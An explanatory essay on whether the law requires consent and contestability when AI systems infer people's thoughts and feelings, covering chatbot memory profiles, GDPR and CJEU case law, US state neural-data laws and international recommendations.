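# Consent and contestability when AI infers what people think and feel: what the law and ethics require

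## What does an AI system do when it models how a person thinks?

Mental-state inference is the use of technology to draw a conclusion about what an identifiable person thinks, feels, believes, intends or is disposed to do. People routinely draw such conclusions about one another, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes it as inferring other people's passing mental states from observable cues. AI systems now do something similar with chat messages, social media posts, video, phone sensors and brain signals, and many of them keep the results. The conclusions a system draws about a person and then stores or uses make up an inferred profile, which excludes anything the person told it. Most of the legal and ethical disputes are about whether the person agreed to that profile, whether she can see and challenge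 it, and what else its holder may do with it.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) presents the Reflective Layer, a research tool that shows people what a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots) can conclude from their own ChatGPT histories. In the paper's illustration of how the tool works, a woman asks a chatbot to help edit a note to her manager requesting sick leave. She mentions that she woke up with a fever again and can still send the client handoff tonight. She writes nothing about how she feels about her job, but the system records an entry titled "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick". It explains that she may feel responsible for keeping work going despite her illness, and gives the entry a confidence of 78%. A second entry concerns a possible ongoing health problem.

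This process has four steps: input, inference, storage and use. The system takes in data, here the woman's messages, and infers a claim that the messages do not contain. It stores that claim and its score in a profile with all the other claims about her. The chatbot may then use the claim to adopt a gentler tone the next time she writes about work, or the company may let an advertiser use it to target her.

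In *Governing Mental-State Inference*, Horiuchi (2026) proposes separate duties for an inference's input, output and use, and argues that compliance at a late stage cannot fix a defect at an early one. For example, if a system covertly steered a conversation to draw out signs of depression, the person's later agreement to some use of the resulting score would not excuse the steering. Horiuchi's output stage covers both drawing the conclusion and storing it, but the two are worth separating because a chatbot can react to a user's apparent mood within one conversation without storing anything.

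Plenty of software predicts what people will do without modeling how they think or feel. Under Horiuchi's definition, a spelling assistant does not model the writer's mind until someone turns the writer's history into a personality or depression profile. Heart-rate readings fall under the definition only when software uses them to infer whether a person is anxious.

### What the person said and what the system concluded

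Monteiro and colleagues separate memory from inference. A memory is a fact that the system has extracted from what the user wrote, even if the system paraphrases it, such as that she asked for help with a sick-leave note or that she has a fever again. An inference goes beyond those facts to something the user did not state, and it draws on general knowledge about workplaces, illness and how people write to their managers. In another of their examples, the system infers from someone's job as a software engineer at Google that this person probably earns $180,000 to $250,000.

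In commercial products, the two occur together. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved about its users. The entries came from 65 of the 80 people who had obtained their data from OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, under EU access rights and then donated it. For 96% of the entries, the researchers found no request from the user to remember anything. 52% of the entries had psychological content, such as a note that the user "has been feeling lonely at times", despite having friends and family.

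That 52% counts psychological entries whether ChatGPT inferred them or the user stated them. If a user tells a chatbot that she is lonely, for example, the entry is psychological but only records what she said. Dash and colleagues checked separately where the entries came from, using a language model as judge and giving it the user's whole history as context. It rated 77% of the entries as direct statements or paraphrases of what the user had written, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the inferences were very slight. When one user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana, which is probably true but is not something the user had said.

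Those entries came from an older design, in which ChatGPT wrote individual notes during a conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new version, describes a background process that goes through many conversations and keeps an up-to-date synthesis of them. Users can read and correct a summary. *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, from the news site The Decoder, describes the result as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, the system now keeps what it inferred as well as facts users stated, and OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may not show everything ChatGPT remembers.

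Confidence labels like the woman's 78% have also appeared in the deployed product. In *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a 2025 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, Johann Rehberger reproduced hidden notes about "assumed user preferences", including an entry labelled "Confidence=high". That entry concerned a liking for structured formatting rather than stress at work, but it had the same form, a claim about the person with a rating attached. The software developer Simon Willison, writing about Rehberger's findings, explained that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of past conversations and inserted it into the context of every new chat. The use step could therefore begin as soon as the user opened a new chat.

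### How a general user model produces such a statement

The Reflective Layer adapts the general user model (GUM), a design that Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft Research described in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025). Most older user models cover one narrow subject, such as a person's taste in music. A GUM accepts anything a large AI model can read, including screenshots, notifications and emails, and turns it into plain sentences about the person.

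The system starts with observations, which are records of what happened on the screen. From these the model writes propositions, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, for example, "User is invited to friend's wedding" gets 1.0 because the invitation says so. The proposition that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets 0.4 because it is an inference. The model also writes out its reasoning, links each proposition to the observations behind it, and sets a decay factor for how fast the proposition goes out of date. A proposition that the user is a PhD student stays true longer than one that they are debugging a memory leak. As new observations arrive, the system retrieves related propositions and revises them.

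The confidence figure is the language model's own rating of its evidence. A score of 78% does not mean that someone followed up 100 women who wrote similar notes and found that 78 of them felt pressure. How well such ratings match the truth has to be tested separately, although Shaikh and colleagues found that participants judged about three quarters of the propositions accurate.

An uncertain proposition can still lead to action. Shaikh and colleagues built an assistant, Gumbo, that watches the user's screen and offers help without waiting for a request. For each possible suggestion the model estimates the probability *P* that the user would find it valuable, the benefit *B* if so, the cost *C₁* of interrupting for nothing, and the cost *C₂* of staying silent when help was wanted. Gumbo interrupts when

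*P* × *B* − (1 − *P*) × *C₁* > −*P* × *C₂*,

which rearranges to *P* > *C₁* / (*B* + *C₁* + *C₂*). If the benefit is 6 and each cost is 2, then the threshold is 2/10, and a suggestion with a one-in-four chance of being welcome gets through. (There is also a limit of one suggestion a minute.) Gumbo did in fact look up a place to rent a suit for the paper's first author. For a suit this is a sensible rule. It is less obviously sensible when the proposition underneath is about someone's state of mind.

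Shaikh and colleagues intended the GUM to belong to its user, who can edit or delete its propositions. But the method does not require the user to own or control the model, and Monteiro and colleagues warn that others could use similar techniques for surveillance or advertising.

The Reflective Layer used the same kind of pipeline on chat histories instead of screenshots. A small model, GPT-4.1 Mini, extracted the observations. A stronger one, GPT-5.1 Chat, wrote the inferences and sorted them into six categories: identity, psychometric traits, interests, behavioural patterns, relationships and goals. It also scored each inference for sensitivity, based on the type of information, the social context, whether the user would expect the inference, and the harm disclosure could do. The entry about work pressure scored 84%.

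The pipeline read up to 100 recent conversations from each of the 18 participants, and up to four of the user's messages from each conversation. It produced 7,395 inferences from 3,746 messages, or about two per message. This measures what a pipeline of this type can infer from ordinary chats. Monteiro and colleagues state that their tool cannot show whether ChatGPT or any other commercial system forms, keeps or uses the same inferences.

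### Other systems that draw conclusions about minds

Chatbots are a recent addition to the systems that model how people think. Scoring personality from text is one of the better-studied uses. Horiuchi discusses work by Peters and Matz, who gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to 200 archived Facebook status updates per person and had the models estimate the Big Five, the five broad traits that many personality psychologists use. The estimates correlated modestly with how the people described themselves. Horiuchi also describes work by Balliu and colleagues, who used no text, only data that smartphones collect passively, to predict how the severity of a person's depression would change over time.

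Emotion recognition systems infer emotions from a person's face or voice. Engelmann and Nissenbaum's *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) cites a 2020 system that classifies emotions in real time from facial expressions and EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The paper also reports that AI models analyse video interviews with millions of job applicants a year to infer their employability, which is a broader judgement than emotion but one that an employer can act on directly. Its other examples include augmented and virtual reality headsets that use biometric and neural data (measurements of nervous system activity) to infer stress and intentions.

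These systems can produce the same output from different kinds of data. Horiuchi imagines an employer who receives a score labelling a job applicant emotionally unstable. The score could come from a wearable device that records neural signals, or from the applicant's writing and old posts. Different laws may apply in the two cases, even though the applicant faces the same employer and the same label.

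Engelmann and Nissenbaum caution that none of this shows that AI can infer "everything from everything". They call the underlying mistake conceptual overfitting, in which developers force a complicated idea, such as an emotion or a character trait, to fit whatever data are convenient, even if the data represent it badly. A system will produce a score whether or not the data represent the idea well.

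### The legal terms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law and has applied since 2018. It governs what organisations do with personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It also covers organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, according to *Chapter I* of the regulation, as published by Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD. A chatbot company in California therefore has to follow it for users in Berlin.

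The duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For the woman with the sick-leave note, this would normally be the company that runs the chatbot. Her employer could also be a controller if it supplied the chatbot and decided what to do with the profiles. According to ISW Legal's summary of the law, *Article 4 — Definitions*, consent has to be a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the person's wishes. Consent is one of several legal grounds a controller can rely on.

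Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge an inference, or a decision based on it, and to have it reviewed and changed. The woman can contest the entry if she can tell the company that it is wrong and someone with the power to change it looks again. Secondary use means using data or a profile for a purpose other than the one the controller collected or made it for. If the company made the entry to help write better emails and then used it to choose her advertisements, that would be secondary use.

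The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, focuses on the AI system instead of the data. It bans some practices and puts heavier duties on uses it classes as high-risk. It binds those who develop or deploy AI systems, so one product can fall under both laws. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has taken effect in stages since, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

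In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came out of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The regulation gives organisations more time to meet the high-risk duties. The existing bans remain in force, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, and most of the transparency duties kept their start date of 2 August 2026. The package's proposed changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

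### Harm from a wrong inference and from a right one

Horiuchi distinguishes two ways an inference can hurt someone. The first is by being wrong. Suppose the woman offered to send the handoff only because she had already finished it, and felt no pressure. If the entry reaches her employer, a manager may take it as a sign that she copes badly and give an important client to somebody else. On this account, the mistake does little damage until an institution relies on it. Participants in the Reflective Layer study also encountered errors. One had pasted a job description into the chat, and the system treated a detail from it as a fact about that person.

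Accurate inferences can also cause harm. Suppose the woman does feel under pressure and has been hiding it from her manager. The entry is then accurate, and it reveals what she was hiding. An employer could learn which staff will keep working through an illness, and an advertiser could time its offers for the weeks when she is worn out. Horiuchi acknowledges that the studies of personality and depression scoring did not test uses like these, so this part of the argument rests on reasoning about incentives. That reasoning is still strong, because better predictions are more useful to someone who wants to watch or influence the person.

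Monteiro and colleagues pair wrong inferences with correction or withdrawal, and accurate but unwelcome ones with limits on whether the system may draw them and who may receive them. A right to correct errors would help the woman in the first case, but in the second there is no error to correct, so she needs a say over whether the entry exists and who receives it.

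## Is an inferred mental state personal data, and does it count as sensitive?

Under the GDPR, personal data must relate to an identifiable person. The woman who asked a chatbot to help with her sick-leave note is identifiable, because the company keeps the entry "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick" under her account. It is less obvious that the entry relates to her, because it came from a system and not from her, it may be wrong, and the company could argue that it is only the company's opinion.

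The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has ruled twice on whether an opinion about someone is that person's personal data. Both cases arose under the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive that defined personal data in the same way.

### Analyses of and opinions on a person

The first case, *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), concerned applicants for Dutch residence permits who asked for the internal documents, known as minutes, in which officials explained their proposed decisions. The minister refused. Each minute listed the applicant's name, nationality, religion and other details, followed by a "legal analysis" that could include the official's view of whether the applicant's statements were credible. The CJEU held that the details were personal data but that the legal analysis in itself was not. It considered the analysis to be, at most, information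 about how the authority had applied the law to the applicant's situation.

If that reasoning covered every assessment of a person, the chatbot company could give the woman her own messages and withhold the profile. Three years later, the court took a much wider view in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant who had failed the same open-book examination four times, asked for his marked script. The accountancy institute refused, and the Irish data protection regulator sided with the institute. The CJEU held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data. It reasoned that "any information" in the definition includes opinions and assessments that relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect. The comments related to Nowak in all three ways. They expressed a view of his knowledge, were written to record an evaluation,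 and could affect his entry into the profession.

The entry about work pressure passes the same test. Its content is a claim about how the woman feels, its purpose is to shape how the system treats her, and its effect may be a gentler reply or a targeted advertisement. The entry is therefore her personal data, whether or not it is true.

In *Data protection in the age of Big Data*, Wachter calls the two judgments inconsistent because one excludes inferences and the other includes them. Wachter adds that even the Nowak judgment did not grant the full set of rights, and its limits on correction matter to anyone who wants to contest a profile. But the judgments are consistent if the test is what the author was assessing. The Dutch official was assessing how the law applied, while the examiner was assessing Nowak himself. On that reading, an entry about someone's feelings is clearly personal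 data, because it assesses that person.

The system's other records are harder to classify. Suppose the company also keeps a note that its internal rules place this user in the group that gets gentler replies. The note somewhat resembles the Dutch legal analysis, and a company could rely on the 2014 judgment to withhold it. But the note also changes how the chatbot treats her, and an effect on the person is one of the links that counted in Nowak.

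The California Consumer Privacy Act defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, psychological trends, attitudes, intelligence and similar characteristics. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers may ask to see these inferences even when the business generated them internally. The provision is clearer than anything in the GDPR, but it covers only inferences drawn to create a profile. A chatbot that guesses a user's mood, softens its tone and records nothing probably falls outside it. The GDPR has no such condition, because it treats any use of personal data as processing.

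### What is on the Article 9 list

Article 9 of the GDPR gives special-category data stricter protection by prohibiting their processing unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The special categories cover racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. The list does not include thoughts, moods, intentions or personality.

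An inference about someone's mind therefore gets the stricter protection only if it also reveals something on the list. Health is the listed category that can cover the most such inferences. The GDPR's definition of health data includes mental health, and recital 35, in the explanatory text before the articles, extends it to a person's past, current or future health status.

If an inferred mental state is ordinary personal data, a company can sometimes rely on its own legitimate interests to process it, provided that the person's interests do not outweigh them, but it cannot do so if the data is sensitive. Ienca and Malgieri (2022) conclude in *Mental data protection and the GDPR* that explicit consent is the only ground available to a company using such sensitive data commercially.

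### Data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact

In OT (2022), the CJEU held that data can count as sensitive even when the sensitive fact has to be inferred. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* recounts that a Lithuanian law required people in receipt of public funds to declare their interests, including those of a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", and that the declarations appeared online. They contained nothing explicit about sexual orientation, but a reader could deduce it from the partner's name. The wording of Article 9 had left some doubt about inferred data, because it covers data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" health or sex life, and "concerning" could be read more narrowly. According to the law firm Wiggin, the court rejected that reading because it would have protected some kinds of sensitive data less than others.

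Two more judgments extended the point to ordinary commercial data. Meta v Bundeskartellamt (2023), a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, concerned Meta's data on people's visits to other websites and apps, some of them about health or religion. Lindenapotheke (2024) concerned an online pharmacy selling non-prescription medicines. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the judgments mean that such data can be sensitive whether or not the company wanted sensitive information, and whether or not the conclusion drawn from it is correct. For example, a customer's name, address and medicine order count as health data even if the medicine is for a neighbour.

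That left open whether almost anything could count, and the CJEU set a limit in *Case C-474/24* (2026), a Grand Chamber judgment of 14 July. Four athletes objected to Austrian anti-doping bodies publishing their names, sports and bans. The court repeated that data count as health data if they can reveal someone's health "by means of an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction". But it held that a doping ban alone does not in principle reveal an athlete's health, and that naming the banned substance is generally not enough either. The substance's name can become health data when combined with other information about the athlete, for example that they took it because of a particular medical condition without having applied for permission to use it as treatment.

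ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) concludes that the same fact can be neutral in one context and sensitive in another. This gives some help to a sports body that publishes one line about each athlete, but much less to a chatbot company, which already has the context. A message about a bad night's sleep reveals little on its own, but the company may hold it alongside two years of other messages from the same person.

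An inferred profile is in one respect simpler than any of these cases. The pharmacy held order details from which somebody could have deduced an illness, whereas the chatbot company holds the deduction itself, written as a sentence with a score. If that sentence is about health, politics or religion, no further deduction is needed.

### Does the controller have to intend the inference?

Commentators disagree about when an inference counts as sensitive, partly because they wrote at different times. Before the OT judgment, Wachter read the case law as applying the stricter rules only where the controller intended to infer something sensitive and had data reliable enough to support the inference. Wachter criticised both conditions. If a system wrongly classifies someone as a woman and they then suffer discrimination, they are no better off because the classification was wrong or unintended.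 The CJEU has since moved to much the same position, and Baker McKenzie now lists the controller's intention among the factors that do not matter.

Häuselmann (2024), in the Leiden doctoral thesis *EU privacy and data protection law applied to AI*, agrees that intention plays no role but argues that only controllers that actually infer special-category data through machine learning have to comply with Article 9. Häuselmann is replying to the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove, who argues that algorithms can now derive sensitive facts from nearly all personal data and that most organisations must therefore be breaking the law. Häuselmann thinks this is exaggerated because few organisations have the skills or money to derive such facts.

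That limit is hard to reconcile with Lindenapotheke, which the CJEU decided about six months after the thesis appeared. The outcome did not depend on whether the pharmacy had inferred anything about its customers. In the July 2026 judgment, too, the CJEU asked only whether the data were capable of revealing health. The disagreement makes no difference to a company that profiles people from their chats and records depression or religious belief, because it has made the inference and Article 9 applies on either view. It does matter for a company that only stores the chats, which may also be holding sensitive data on the CJEU's wording. That seems the better reading of the law as it stands.

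Purpose does matter for one item on the list, biometric data, which are special-category data only when the controller uses them to identify a particular person. It matters more widely in California, where consumers can tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive personal information, but only when the business handles that information to infer characteristics about them.

### Mental data and the gap in the list

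Ienca and Malgieri define mental data as any data that can be organised and processed to infer a person's mental states, whether cognitive (such as remembering), affective (feeling) or conative (wanting or intending). Brain recordings, voice recordings, written text and purchase preferences can all be mental data, but a brain scan that shows only anatomy is not. Since the definition depends on what someone could infer, the woman's messages are mental data before any system has analysed them.

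They wrote in 2022 that software may detect that a person is afraid but cannot tell what the person is afraid of. Profiles built from chats can include the cause, because users describe their own circumstances. The entry about the woman, for example, gives both her feeling and its supposed cause.

Ienca and Malgieri find that the Article 9 list leaves out some mental data. If a social media platform tracks its users' moods, for example, those moods are sensitive only if someone can show a link, even an indirect one, to health, sexuality or beliefs. In an earlier paper on brain data, Rainey and colleagues attributed this gap to the controller's declared purpose. They argued that data would not count as health data if the controller did not collect them for healthcare. Ienca and Malgieri reply that Article 9 covers data "revealing" sensitive facts, whatever the purpose, and that the gap exists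 because the list is too short. The CJEU's later judgments support their view that Article 9 applies whatever the purpose.

Their treatment of health is less settled. They argue for reading mental health so broadly that it includes any cognitive process or affective state, which would close most of the gap. But shortly afterwards they write that emotions are not sensitive in themselves, and that emotions inferred from text or voice would rarely qualify. They make an exception for emotions detected with biometric tools such as facial recognition. Given the wording of Article 9, that exception seems to apply only if the tool also identifies the person, which would exclude a camera that rates the facial expressions of unidentified shoppers.

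Despite the gap, Ienca and Malgieri conclude that the GDPR is adequate, because some of its duties depend on how risky the processing is rather than on the category of data. The main one, in Article 35, requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any high-risk processing. EU regulators have published a list of risk indicators, including scoring people, monitoring them systematically, using new technology and processing data about vulnerable groups such as employees or patients. Ienca and Malgieri say that two indicators are enough to require an assessment, and that most systems that infer mental states would have at least two.

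They propose a Mental Data Protection Impact Assessment for this field. The controller would describe the processing and the logic of the technology, test whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's fundamental rights, and set out measures to reduce them, which could include auditing and changing the algorithm. If serious risks remained, the controller would consult the data protection authority, which could give advice or impose obligations.

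Häuselmann concludes that only new legislation can add mental data to the list of sensitive data in Article 9, because the article contains no phrase such as "for instance" that would let a court extend the list. Häuselmann also rejects replacing the list with a test of how the data are used, because controllers define their own purposes and would have every reason to describe a harmful use as harmless. Fonseca (2024), writing about brain-computer interfaces, also wants the GDPR expanded to protect thoughts.

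Ienca and Malgieri agree with Häuselmann that mental data deserve the higher standard of Article 9. They disagree about whether impact assessments make up for its absence, and Häuselmann has the stronger case. The controller carries out the assessment itself, and the person concerned has no veto. Article 9 prohibits processing by default, so a company that wants to use the data to sell advertising has to get the person's consent first.

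### The attempt to redefine personal data

EU legislators are revising the GDPR, but none of the main proposals would lengthen its list of sensitive data categories. The Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal would have changed the definition of personal data. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, data that someone could use to identify an individual would no longer necessarily have counted as personal.

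The change could have mattered a lot for inferred profiles. Suppose the chatbot company replaced the woman's name with a code and passed her profile to an advertising firm that could not find out who she was. The firm might then have argued that it held no personal data and so owed her nothing under the GDPR, even though it knew that she worked through illness and was anxious about her job.

Member states already opposed the amendment in February 2026. The EU's data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the amendment "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Council's position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation,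 which means replacing names with codes. It would also allow the use of sensitive data to verify identity biometrically and to train AI models, subject to new safeguards.

The Council's position is not law. White reported the next day that negotiations between the Council, the European Parliament and the Commission could begin only once Parliament had agreed its own position. Until the three reach a deal, the current definition and the CJEU's reading of it continue to apply.

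### Four inferences about the same woman

Suppose the system keeps reading the woman's messages and adds three entries to the one about work pressure: that she may be depressed, that she leans to the left, and that she has a short attention span. All four entries are personal data, for the reasons the CJEU gave in Nowak, but Article 9 applies to only some of them.

Depression is the clearest example of a sensitive inference, because the GDPR's definition of health data explicitly includes mental health. Article 9 still applies if the inference has a low confidence score, since a conclusion does not have to be correct to count. It also applies if the inference is phrased as a risk of becoming depressed next year, because recital 35 includes future health.

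Political leaning is nearly as clear, because political opinions are on the list. An entry saying that she leans left is sensitive even if the system guessed it from one complaint about sick pay. An entry saying that she cares about working conditions is less clearly sensitive, because many people of all parties care about them. A court would have to ask whether someone could deduce her politics from that entry combined with the rest of the profile.

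Whether an inference of stress is sensitive depends on how the system words the entry and what it stores with it. On Ienca and Malgieri's narrower view, feeling under pressure at work is an ordinary emotion and falls outside Article 9. But this entry is titled "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick", which makes it health data because it reveals an illness as well as a feeling. If the company deleted "While Sick", the entry on its own would probably be ordinary personal data. It would probably become sensitive again if stored with the second entry, about a possible ongoing health problem, or with a month of similar entries that suggested burnout.

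Attention span is the trait most likely to fall outside the list, because it is a cognitive trait and no item covers it. Ienca and Malgieri reach the same result for consumer devices that claim to measure concentration. That would change if the system used her attention span as a sign of a disorder such as ADHD, since the entry would then be information about her health. Without that link, an employer that obtained the score could try to rely on its own legitimate interests to use it without asking her. It would probably still have to carry out an impact assessment, because it would be scoring people and those people are its employees. Yet a manager deciding who gets an important client might well care more about her attention span than about her politics.

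## Do brain-data laws cover what is inferred from words and behaviour?

Horiuchi compares two cases in which an employer's score labels a job applicant "emotionally unstable". The score comes from a wearable device that records neural signals, such as a headband, in one case and from the applicant's writing and old posts in the other. Everything else is the same, including the label, the accuracy, the hiring decision and how long the employer keeps the score, so if the law treats the two cases differently, the only possible reason is where the data came from.

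Neither source shows the applicant's mind directly. Peters and Matz found that Facebook-based personality estimates had an average correlation of only 0.29 with people's own ratings, so the estimates accounted for about 8% of the variation between people. Brain signals, by contrast, require reasoning backwards from brain activity to a mental state, which the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack analysed as "reverse inference". The strength of that inference depends on how common the state is and how often the signal appears without it. Suppose that 20 of 100 applicants are anxious, and that a signal appears in 80% of the anxious ones and 40% of the rest. The headband flags 16 anxious people and 32 calm ones, so two thirds of those it flags are calm.

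Under the GDPR, both scores are personal data, and whether they count as sensitive depends on what they reveal, regardless of how the employer got them. Whether most brain-data laws apply depends on how the data was measured.

### What counts as neural data in US states

Colorado passed the first US state law on neural data in 2024, and California, Montana and Connecticut followed. Vermont passed the fifth in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*, and Delaware has since added a sixth. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compared the definitions in the first four laws. Three of them cover both the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) and the peripheral nervous system (the nerves that connect it to the rest of the body).

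| State and start date | What the law protects | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Device-processable measurements of either nervous system, if someone uses or intends to use them for identification | Consent before processing |
| California, January 2025 | Measurements of either nervous system, but nothing inferred from nonneural information | The person can limit use of the data to infer characteristics |
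| Montana, October 2025 | Data from neurotechnology or from measuring either nervous system, but not physical effects such as breathing rate | Express consent, and separate consent before passing the data on |
| Connecticut, July 2026 | Measurements of the central nervous system only | Consent before processing |
| Delaware, January 2027 | Neural data, and inferences from any data that reveal a sensitive category | Consent, and processing must be reasonably necessary |

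The first four laws do not treat a score inferred from posts as neural data. California's definition expressly excludes it, and the others exclude it because nobody measured the applicant's nervous system. The applicant may still have ordinary privacy rights over the score, such as the right to see inferences under California law.

Most of these laws would not help the applicant with the headband either. Colorado protects neural data only when someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person, and an employer looking for emotional instability already knows who the applicant is. Victory doubts that the Colorado law covers many consumer uses, because companies do not currently identify people by their neural data. Montana added its rules to a genetic privacy act without changing which companies the act covers, so the rules may apply only to companies that also handle genetic data.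 Colorado and Connecticut exclude job applicants and employees from their general privacy acts.

Of the four, that leaves California, whose privacy act covers job applicants. But it does not require the employer to get consent first. The applicant has to tell the employer to limit its use of the data, which is awkward when the employer is deciding whether to hire them.

These limits reflect the legislators' aims. Sean Pauzauskie, medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for such laws, told KFF Health News that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana are meant to protect the neural data itself, not to regulate the AI that uses it.

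Cooley (2026) counted nine new neural-data bills in six states in the first six weeks of 2026. One of them, Illinois SB 2994, would stop employers from requesting neurotechnology data or relying on it in hiring, which would cover the headband but not the posts. According to Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States*, some proposals count information derived from behaviour as neural data. That would extend protection to the posts, but it uses "neural" much more broadly than usual.

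### California's workplace ban and Delaware's inferences

California took a different approach with AB 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state, or to collect neural data. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026).

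The ban on inferring emotions applies whatever the source of the data. The law's definition of a surveillance tool can include any system that collects employees' communications or data on their behaviour, so the ban covers software that reads staff messages for signs of stress. The EU's AI Act also bans inferring emotions at work, but the European Commission reads that ban as covering only biometric data, not written text.

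AB 1883 does not protect the applicant, though, because it defines an employee as a person employed by an employer. Suppose the applicant gets the job and the employer runs the same test again. If it uses the headband, it breaks the law as soon as its AI tool collects the neural data, whatever the tool concludes from them. If it uses the posts, it breaks the law only if "emotionally unstable" describes an emotional state, and the employer could argue that it describes a lasting trait. A score for political leaning or attention span inferred from text would fall outside the ban.

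CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the bill would also have stopped employers from inferring religious beliefs or disability, and would have let workers sue. The final version leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a penalty of up to $500 per violation. One clause still mentions an employee recovering the penalty, which looks like a remnant of the deleted right to sue. The bill also exempts some federally regulated aviation, space and defence work.

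A separate California bill, SB 44, would have allowed companies to use data from brain-computer interfaces only for the purpose for which they collected it. The bill failed in February 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB44*.

Delaware amended its general privacy act in September 2026, and the changes apply from January 2027. Under the amendments, inferences count as sensitive when a company uses them "to reveal or identify" a sensitive category, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026). Health is one of those categories, so a score inferred from someone's posts would be sensitive if it revealed a mental health condition. It is less clear that the label "emotionally unstable" would reveal one.

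Delaware's rules on reports may matter more to the applicant. Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* explains that a company must sign a contract with the recipient before it passes on a report about a resident for use in a significant decision, such as hiring. The contract must require the recipient to notify the resident of any adverse action based on the report. The rule covers job applicants, and because a report can contain any personal data, it applies equally to a score from a headband and a score from posts. It would not apply if the employer produced the score itself, because no report would pass to a third party.

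Vermont's law has the broadest wording but the least effect. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises a right to "mental and neural data privacy". The word "mental" could cover conclusions drawn from someone's posts, but the act does not define it and contains no consent rule or penalty. According to Cooley's summary, the bill as introduced included definitions, a duty to delete neural data when someone withdraws consent, and a right to sue. The legislature removed all three and told an advisory council to propose definitions by 15 January 2027.

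### Chile's constitution and Girardi v Emotiv

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 through Law 21.383, which requires scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and psychological integrity. The amendment also directs legislators to give particular protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it.

The country's Supreme Court applied the amendment in Girardi v Emotiv (2023). Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought an Emotiv consumer headset that records brain activity. He complained that Emotiv stored the recordings on its own servers and would not let users export them without a paid licence. Emotiv answered that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research. The court ruled for Girardi, holding that using the data for research needed its own consent, and ordered Emotiv to delete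 the recordings. It also told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

The judgment shows that a constitutional right can work without a detailed statute. But the dispute was about the recordings, not any conclusion Emotiv drew from them. An applicant whose employer used a headband could rely on the same constitutional text, while one whose employer used old posts would have to rely on the general rights to privacy and psychological integrity.

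### International recommendations

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology on 11 November 2025. Horiuchi highlights four of its paragraphs, including paragraphs 17 and 83. Paragraph 17 applies the same ethical principles to neural, indirect neural and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states, so it covers data from posts as well as from a headband. In paragraph 83, UNESCO recommends flexible rules that vary with the level of risk.

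In paragraphs 85 and 86, UNESCO asks its member states to consider classing all three kinds of data as sensitive personal data. It also wants safeguards for cases where a company makes access to goods or services depend on the data, shares them without a proper legal basis or explicit opt-in, or uses them for targeted advertising without free and informed consent.

None of this binds anyone directly. UNESCO's constitution requires member states to submit a recommendation to their competent authorities within a year and to report on what they have done, but not to adopt it. The applicant could not sue the employer under paragraph 17, but a legislator could copy it into law.

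The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own non-binding Recommendation on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology in 2019. One of its principles is to safeguard personal brain data and other information gained through neurotechnology, which covers data from the headband but not the posts.

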